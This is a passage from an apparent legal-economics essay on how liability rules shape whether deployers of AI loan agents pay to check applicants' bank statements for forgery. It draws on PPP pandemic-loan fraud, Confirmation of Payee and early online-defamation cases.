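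Negligence and strict liability give the deployer the same incentive to buy this check, but different incentives to look for a better one. A strictly liable deployer still owes $800,000 for the forgeries the check misses, so it has a reason to look for a better method. Under negligence, the lender's lawyers have to find that method and persuade a court that a reasonable business would have used it. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares ways of holding companies liable for their employees' wrongs and makes a similar point, that strict liability uses what the firm already knows about prevention and requires courts to know less.

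All this depends on how many forgeries end in a loss. At the earlier rate of one in ten, the check costs more than it saves, and even a strictly liable deployer would rather pay damages than run it. The check is worth its cost once about 18 per cent of forgeries would each cost a lender $40,000.

### Alerts and wilful blindness

The doctrine of wilful blindness does little to hold a deployer liable if it never installs a check. Even if a court treated going without one as deliberate avoidance, *Global-Tech* also requires that the deployer believed forgery was highly likely, and each statement in the example has only a 0.5 per cent chance of being forged.

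The timing also helps the deployer, because when it designs the agent, nobody has uploaded anything and there is no particular statement to suspect. A company that wants to stay ignorant is therefore safer leaving out a check from the start than switching off one that has begun finding forgeries.

Installing the check could increase the deployer's liability. A flagged statement has a 13 per cent chance of being forged, which is hard to call a high probability, so an American deployer might file all 229 flagged applications without asking questions and still not count as knowing about the 30 forgeries. An English court would ask whether a manager had a firmly grounded suspicion about a specific statement and decided not to confirm it. An alert could meet that test if it gives a reason, such as a balance that doesn't add up, and the flagged statement is 26 times as likely as average to be forged.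 The deployer could then owe up to $1.2 million for ignoring its alerts, at least for claims in which such knowledge is enough, while a competitor with no check owed nothing.

The more accurate a check's alerts are, the greater the legal risk of ignoring them, so a cynical deployer has a reason to prefer a bad check. If the check flagged 2,000 honest applicants to catch the same 30 forgeries, about 1.5 per cent of its alerts would be right, and managers could say that they had installed a check and learned almost nothing from it. Emails showing that they chose the product for this reason would damage that defence, but few managers would write them.

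The wilful blindness doctrine encourages checking more effectively once a deployer has bought a reasonably accurate forgery check, because calling banks about every flagged file costs little and protects the deployer against an accusation of ignoring the alerts. The doctrine gives deployers only a weak incentive to spend $200,000 on producing those alerts.

### Reasons to check anyway

A lender that runs its own loan agent loses money when a borrower defaults, so it would buy the check under any of these rules. An independent deployer that earns a fee per application doesn't have that incentive, but lenders can create one by contract. In the example, the check costs $7,330 for each forgery it catches. If lenders could recover slightly more than that from the deployer for every forged application, the deployer would save money by checking.

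Lenders can also stop accepting the deployer's applications. At a fee of $100 each, 10,000 applications bring in $1 million, so losing a lender that takes a quarter of them would cost the deployer $250,000, more than the check does. But the lender first has to notice that one agent is sending it an unusual number of forgeries. A borrower may default a year after the loan, for what looks like an ordinary reason, and a small lender may never see the pattern.

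Checks also provide evidence of good faith. A deployer accused of building its agent for fraud could point to the forgeries it refused to file, and Mukherjee and Chang want defendants to be able to cite a system's design in their defence in this way. Such evidence has limited value under an intent standard, because a deployer with an ordinary lawful product is already fairly safe from liability.

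### How liability can discourage looking

A company has to decide how careful to be, and also whether to find out how much care it needs to take. Shavell (1992) analysed the second decision in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. According to the summary of his results in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), strict liability leads a company to gather as much information as is worthwhile for society, while the effect of a negligence rule depends on its details.

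Suppose the deployer thinks it equally likely that 5 or 95 of its 10,000 applications contain forgeries. The check costs about $220,000. It prevents $120,000 of losses if there are 5 forgeries and $2.28 million if there are 95. A strictly liable deployer that doesn't know which number is right will run the check, because it prevents $1.2 million of losses on average. For $15,000, the deployer could first confirm a random sample of 1,000 statements with the issuing banks, which would probably show which number is right. Half the time, it would learn that it could save about $100,000 by dropping the check, so the information is worth about $50,000.

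Under an actual-knowledge rule, checking the same sample would not benefit the deployer and would leave it with a list of forgeries to explain. Under negligence, the benefit depends on the court's test. Ignorance may lower the standard if the court considers only whether the deployer took reasonable care given what it knew, but it does not help if the court also considers whether the deployer should have found out. Louis Kaplow and Shavell also argued that negligence can give companies too much incentive to gather information, because a company that meets the standard escapes liability altogether.

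Bajtelsmit and Thistle add insurance to the analysis. An insured deployer that doesn't know its forgery rate pays a premium based on the average. If it finds out, its premium may fall to almost nothing or nearly double. They call this uncertainty "classification risk", and show that a company that dislikes risk may prefer not to know its rate, under strict liability as well as negligence. An insurer could reduce the problem by requiring the sample before offering cover.

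The figures in the table apply only if lenders discover every forgery. If they discover only one in ten, a strictly liable deployer expects to pay $200,000 without the check and $299,900 with it, so it won't buy the check. Economists usually propose dividing the harm by the chance of detection, which would make the deployer pay $400,000 for each forgery discovered.

But higher damages can discourage other kinds of checking. Suppose lenders noticed 5 of last month's 50 forgeries, and the deployer is thinking of running its new check on the old files. The check would find about 27 of the other 45. If those findings came out in court, the deployer would owe another $1.08 million at ordinary damages, or $10.8 million if damages were multiplied by ten. It might well leave the old files unchecked, and then it wouldn't learn which brokers or methods the forgers used.

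Arlen (1994) pointed out in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that a company that monitors its staff may deter some crimes, but also increases the chance that the authorities will punish it for the rest. Arlen and Kraakman therefore distinguish preventive measures, which make wrongdoing harder, from policing measures, which make its discovery more likely. They argue that strict liability generally encourages prevention but may discourage policing. A document check can be both a preventive and a policing measure, because it stops some forgeries and leaves records of others.

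Their preferred solution is a mixed rule with high penalties, which a court reduces for companies that monitor and report wrongdoing. Those companies remain liable for the harm, adjusted for the chance of detection, so they still have a reason to prevent it. Hamdani and Klement argue, however, that harsh penalties on a whole professional firm might discourage monitoring within it, although people often assume that the threat of collapse makes firms careful.

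These arguments mainly concern a company's own staff, whom it can supervise and dismiss. The borrower is a customer, so the deployer is closer to a gatekeeper, which Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) defines as someone who can disrupt another person's wrong by refusing to cooperate. Kraakman thought such liability worked only if the gatekeeper could stop the wrong reliably and detect it at reasonable cost. Reliability may be a bigger problem here than cost, because a borrower whom one agent turns away can try another or apply to the lender herself. If half of the 30 rejected borrowers succeeded elsewhere, the check would prevent $600,000 of losses instead of $1.2 million. It would still be worth buying, but the case for requiring every deployer to check would become stronger than the case for requiring only one to.

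### Pandemic loans in the United States

The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) shows what some lenders did when the government bore the cost of fraud. Between April 2020 and May 2021, private lenders made nearly $800 billion in PPP loans to small businesses. The government guaranteed the loans and forgave them if businesses spent enough of the money on wages and other permitted costs.

According to a 2022 staff report by the House of Representatives' Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, lenders in the Paycheck Protection Program had to confirm that they had received the borrower's certifications and evidence of payroll, confirm the average monthly payroll cost, and follow anti-money-laundering rules. They did not have to assess whether the borrower could repay. They could otherwise rely on what borrowers certified, and the rules protected lenders that complied if the borrower had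 lied.

Lenders also earned a fee on every loan, at first 5 per cent on the smaller ones. From December 2020, the fee on loans of up to $50,000 was $2,500 or half the loan, whichever was less, so the fee on a $5,000 loan rose from $250 to $2,500. A lender that rejected a suspicious application for $5,000 gave up a $2,500 fee without avoiding any loss of its own. Lenders made $36.2 billion in processing fees, according to CFO Dive.

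Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, compared loan records with other data to look for businesses that had never registered, several businesses at one home address, implausibly high pay per employee, and job numbers that differed from those given to another relief programme. McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes* reports that 12 per cent of loans, worth $64 billion, had at least one of these warning signs. Among fintech lenders, which lend mainly online, the figure was 23 per cent. Griffin and colleagues also found that suspicious lending by fintechs in 2021 was four times its level at the start of the programme, and that the government forgave suspicious loans at about the same rate as others.

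These signs do not prove fraud, since a couple can run two real businesses from one house. One lender, Capital Plus, also disputed the data, saying the study appeared to count loans the lender had never made, according to Financial Advisor's *Fintechs Found To Be Much More Likely To OK Suspicious PPP Loans*.

The internal messages in the House report are more direct evidence of incentives. A risk manager at Kabbage, the lender that later settled with the Justice Department, told staff that "the risk here is not ours – it is SBA's risk". The SBA is the Small Business Administration, which ran the programme. Kabbage cut its risk and account review teams by about half between May and June 2020, while fraud was surging. Blueacorn, which processed applications for lenders, received over $1 billion in fees and spent $8.6 million of it on preventing fraud. Its reviewers said they were told to spend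 less than 30 seconds on each application.

The liability rule does not fully explain the suspicious loans, because traditional banks and some fintechs worked under the same rule and had fewer of them. Square and Intuit had some of the lowest rates of suspicious loans, which Griffin attributed to their reputations and established procedures. Another fintech, Bluevine, had high levels of fraud at first, but fraud incidents fell steeply after its partner, Celtic Bank, pressed it to add new software and manual reviews. The Cato Institute's *Who Committed PPP Fraud?* objects that the House report mentions twelve fintechs but describes only four as sources of fraud.

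Fraudsters may also have chosen certain lenders because their friends did. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, 2024) found that suspicious loans spread between socially connected areas, which often used the same fintech lenders. But people presumably recommended lenders that had approved their own applications. Police in Florida recorded gang members discussing Blueacorn and Womply, another company that screened applications.

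No lender made PPP loans under negligence or strict liability, so the programme can't show how much fraud another rule would have prevented. It was also an emergency programme, and slower checks might have bankrupted some honest businesses. But the evidence shows that several companies spent very little on checking when they earned a fee for each approval and the government took the loss. A company that deploys an AI loan agent under an actual-knowledge rule would be in much the same position, except that the lenders who lost money could stop doing business with it.

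### Compulsory checks on payees' names

British and European regulators, by contrast, require a check on bank transfers. For years, British banks sent money to whatever account number the customer typed and ignored the name. Confirmation of Payee compares the name the customer typed with the one on the receiving account and warns the customer if they differ. A bank can't do this alone, because only the receiving bank knows the account holder's name. Each bank that joined would spend money partly to protect its rivals' customers, so it had little reason to join first.

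The Payment Systems Regulator ordered Britain's six largest banking groups to introduce the check in 2020. It later extended the requirement to about 400 more firms, partly because fraudsters were moving to accounts at firms without the check. Dutch banks had started offering a similar service voluntarily in 2017, so compulsion isn't always necessary.

Under the European Union's Instant Payments Regulation, payment firms in the euro area have had to offer the check free of charge since October 2025. A firm that fails to carry it out must refund the payer if the money goes to the wrong account as a result. A firm that carries it out properly isn't liable merely because the payer supplied the wrong account number. Checking therefore reduces a European bank's liability, whereas the credit union in *Studco* gained nothing from comparing names, and its own unread warnings were used against it.

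The British mandate got banks to install the check, but its effect on total fraud is less clear. UK Finance put losses from authorised push payment fraud at £420.7 million in 2020 and £583.2 million in 2021, the first full year after the largest banks introduced the check. Losses might have risen further without it, since the pandemic had moved much of life online. Fraudsters can also persuade victims to ignore a warning, or avoid triggering one by giving them the real name on the account.

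Matching a name is also easier than judging a bank statement, because the receiving bank has a definitive answer. A similar rule for loan agents might also have to require banks to confirm a customer's statement promptly when a deployer asks with the customer's permission. Otherwise, deployers would have to rely on software that misses many forgeries.

### The online services that moderated

Two American defamation cases show how a court can penalise a company for checking. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the online service carried a daily newsletter called Rumorville, which a separate company wrote and uploaded. A competitor of the newsletter sued CompuServe over statements in it. CompuServe had not reviewed the newsletter, and the federal court ruled in its favour, treating it like a bookshop, which is liable only if it knows or has reason to know of the defamation.

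In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), an anonymous user of Prodigy's financial bulletin board accused a brokerage of fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as a family-friendly service, published content guidelines, used software to screen for offensive language and had volunteers who could delete posts. A New York trial court held that these efforts made Prodigy a publisher, like a newspaper, so the brokerage did not have to prove that Prodigy knew about the posts. Prodigy would have been safer if it had moderated nothing. (Two of the brokerage's leaders later pleaded guilty to fraud.)

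Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information from others, and a service is not liable for removing objectionable material in good faith. This ended the penalty for moderating, but also most liability for failing to moderate. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court applied the protection even though the service had received complaints, partly because liability after notice would give services a reason not to check what users post.

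Many services have moderated since then to keep users and advertisers, while others have done very little. Section 230 therefore only partly supports the case for protecting deployers. It shows that a legislature can remove a disincentive to check, but a rule that protects firms whether or not they check leaves only market pressure to make them do so. The two cases are also limited evidence of how companies behave, because Congress intervened within a year of the Prodigy decision, before anyone could learn much about whether services had cut back their moderation.

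An American deployer might even try to use Section 230 against the lender, arguing that the borrower provided the forged statement. A court would have to decide whether the lender was suing the deployer as a publisher or for carelessly preparing and filing an application. The defence would be much weaker for a month of figures that the agent invented, because nobody else provided them.

### Rules that could reward checking

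The table applies possible rules to the same illustrative figures. Unless a row says otherwise, the deployer is liable only for forgeries it actually knew about.

| Rule | Bill without checks | Bill with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour for deployers that check | $0 | $219,900 |
| Safe harbour for deployers that check, with strict liability for the rest | $2,000,000 | $219,900 |
| Strict liability, doubled for deployers that don't check | $4,000,000 | $1,019,900 |
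| Duty to act on alerts | $0 | $219,900 |
| Mandatory check, with a $500,000 penalty for omitting it | $500,000 | $219,900 |

A safe harbour has no effect if the deployer faces no liability outside it, which was Justice Sotomayor's complaint about the copyright ruling in *Cox*. If the deployer is strictly liable outside it, a safe harbour gives the deployer a very strong reason to buy the qualifying check, but no reason to catch the other 20 forgeries. Lenders would bear those losses, and deployers would look for the cheapest product that qualified. Arlen opposes a complete compliance defence for companies, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, though she supports agreements that let prosecutors defer or drop charges.

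The doubled-liability row is closer to Arlen and Kraakman's mixed rule. A deployer that checks saves almost $3 million but still pays for what it misses, so it keeps looking for ways to improve its checks. Doubled liability is harsh on a small company, and a lender that can collect $80,000 for a $40,000 loss might be tempted to approve doubtful applications from deployers that don't check. Part of the money could go to the state to avoid that temptation.

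A milder option, which IMDA's working group discussed, is to shift evidential burdens through legal presumptions. For example, if a deployer ran no check, a court could presume that a check would have caught the forgery. The deployer would then have to show that reasonable software would have missed it. That is fair if the deployer has kept the file, but harder to do if it has deleted it.

A duty to act on alerts, which seems an obvious response to cases such as *Studco*, applies only to deployers that have alerts. If a deployer can avoid the duty by not buying a check, the rule may make checks less common. The duty also needs a threshold, because a duty to act on every alert would make a deployer investigate 199 honest applicants to find 30 forgeries.

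Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, considers a related proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels. Law firms, banks and accountants would have to report suspicions about their clients to a regulator, and would receive immunity for reporting in good faith. Because the duty begins at suspicion, it is harder to avoid with what Tuch calls a "head-in-the-sand" approach.

The scope of the immunity is hard to set. If it is narrow, a report may increase the firm's risk of liability by showing that it had seen a warning sign and should have investigated further. Broad immunity gives the firm less reason to investigate after reporting, so a deployer could report all 229 flagged borrowers, file their applications and leave the regulator to find the 30 forgers. Tuch supports the proposal anyway, and suggests encouraging gatekeepers in the same transaction to share information with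 each other. The deployer could do this by sending its alert to the lender with the application, although the lender might then reject everyone with an alert, including honest applicants.

A mandatory check is the most direct way to deal with deployers that would rather not know whether a document is forged. It also makes a knowledge standard more useful, because deployers can no longer avoid alerts by designing an agent that doesn't check.

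In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, regulation falls short because the regulator doesn't know enough about each company's risks, and liability falls short because victims may not sue or the company may be unable to pay. Shavell concludes that using both is generally better than relying on either alone. For loan agents, that might mean requiring a few checks, such as adding up the running balance and comparing the account holder's name with the applicant's, and holding companies liable for carelessness in anything those checks don't cover. The required checks would protect lenders from start-ups with too little money to be deterred by a lawsuit, and liability would give larger companies a reason to do more than the minimum.

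A fixed list of checks would go out of date as forgers adapted to it. A regulator could instead require deployers to catch a set share of test forgeries without flagging too many genuine documents, and let them choose the method. But most products failed similar tests of identity checks run by the Department of Homeland Security, so a demanding standard might at first leave deployers with few products to buy.
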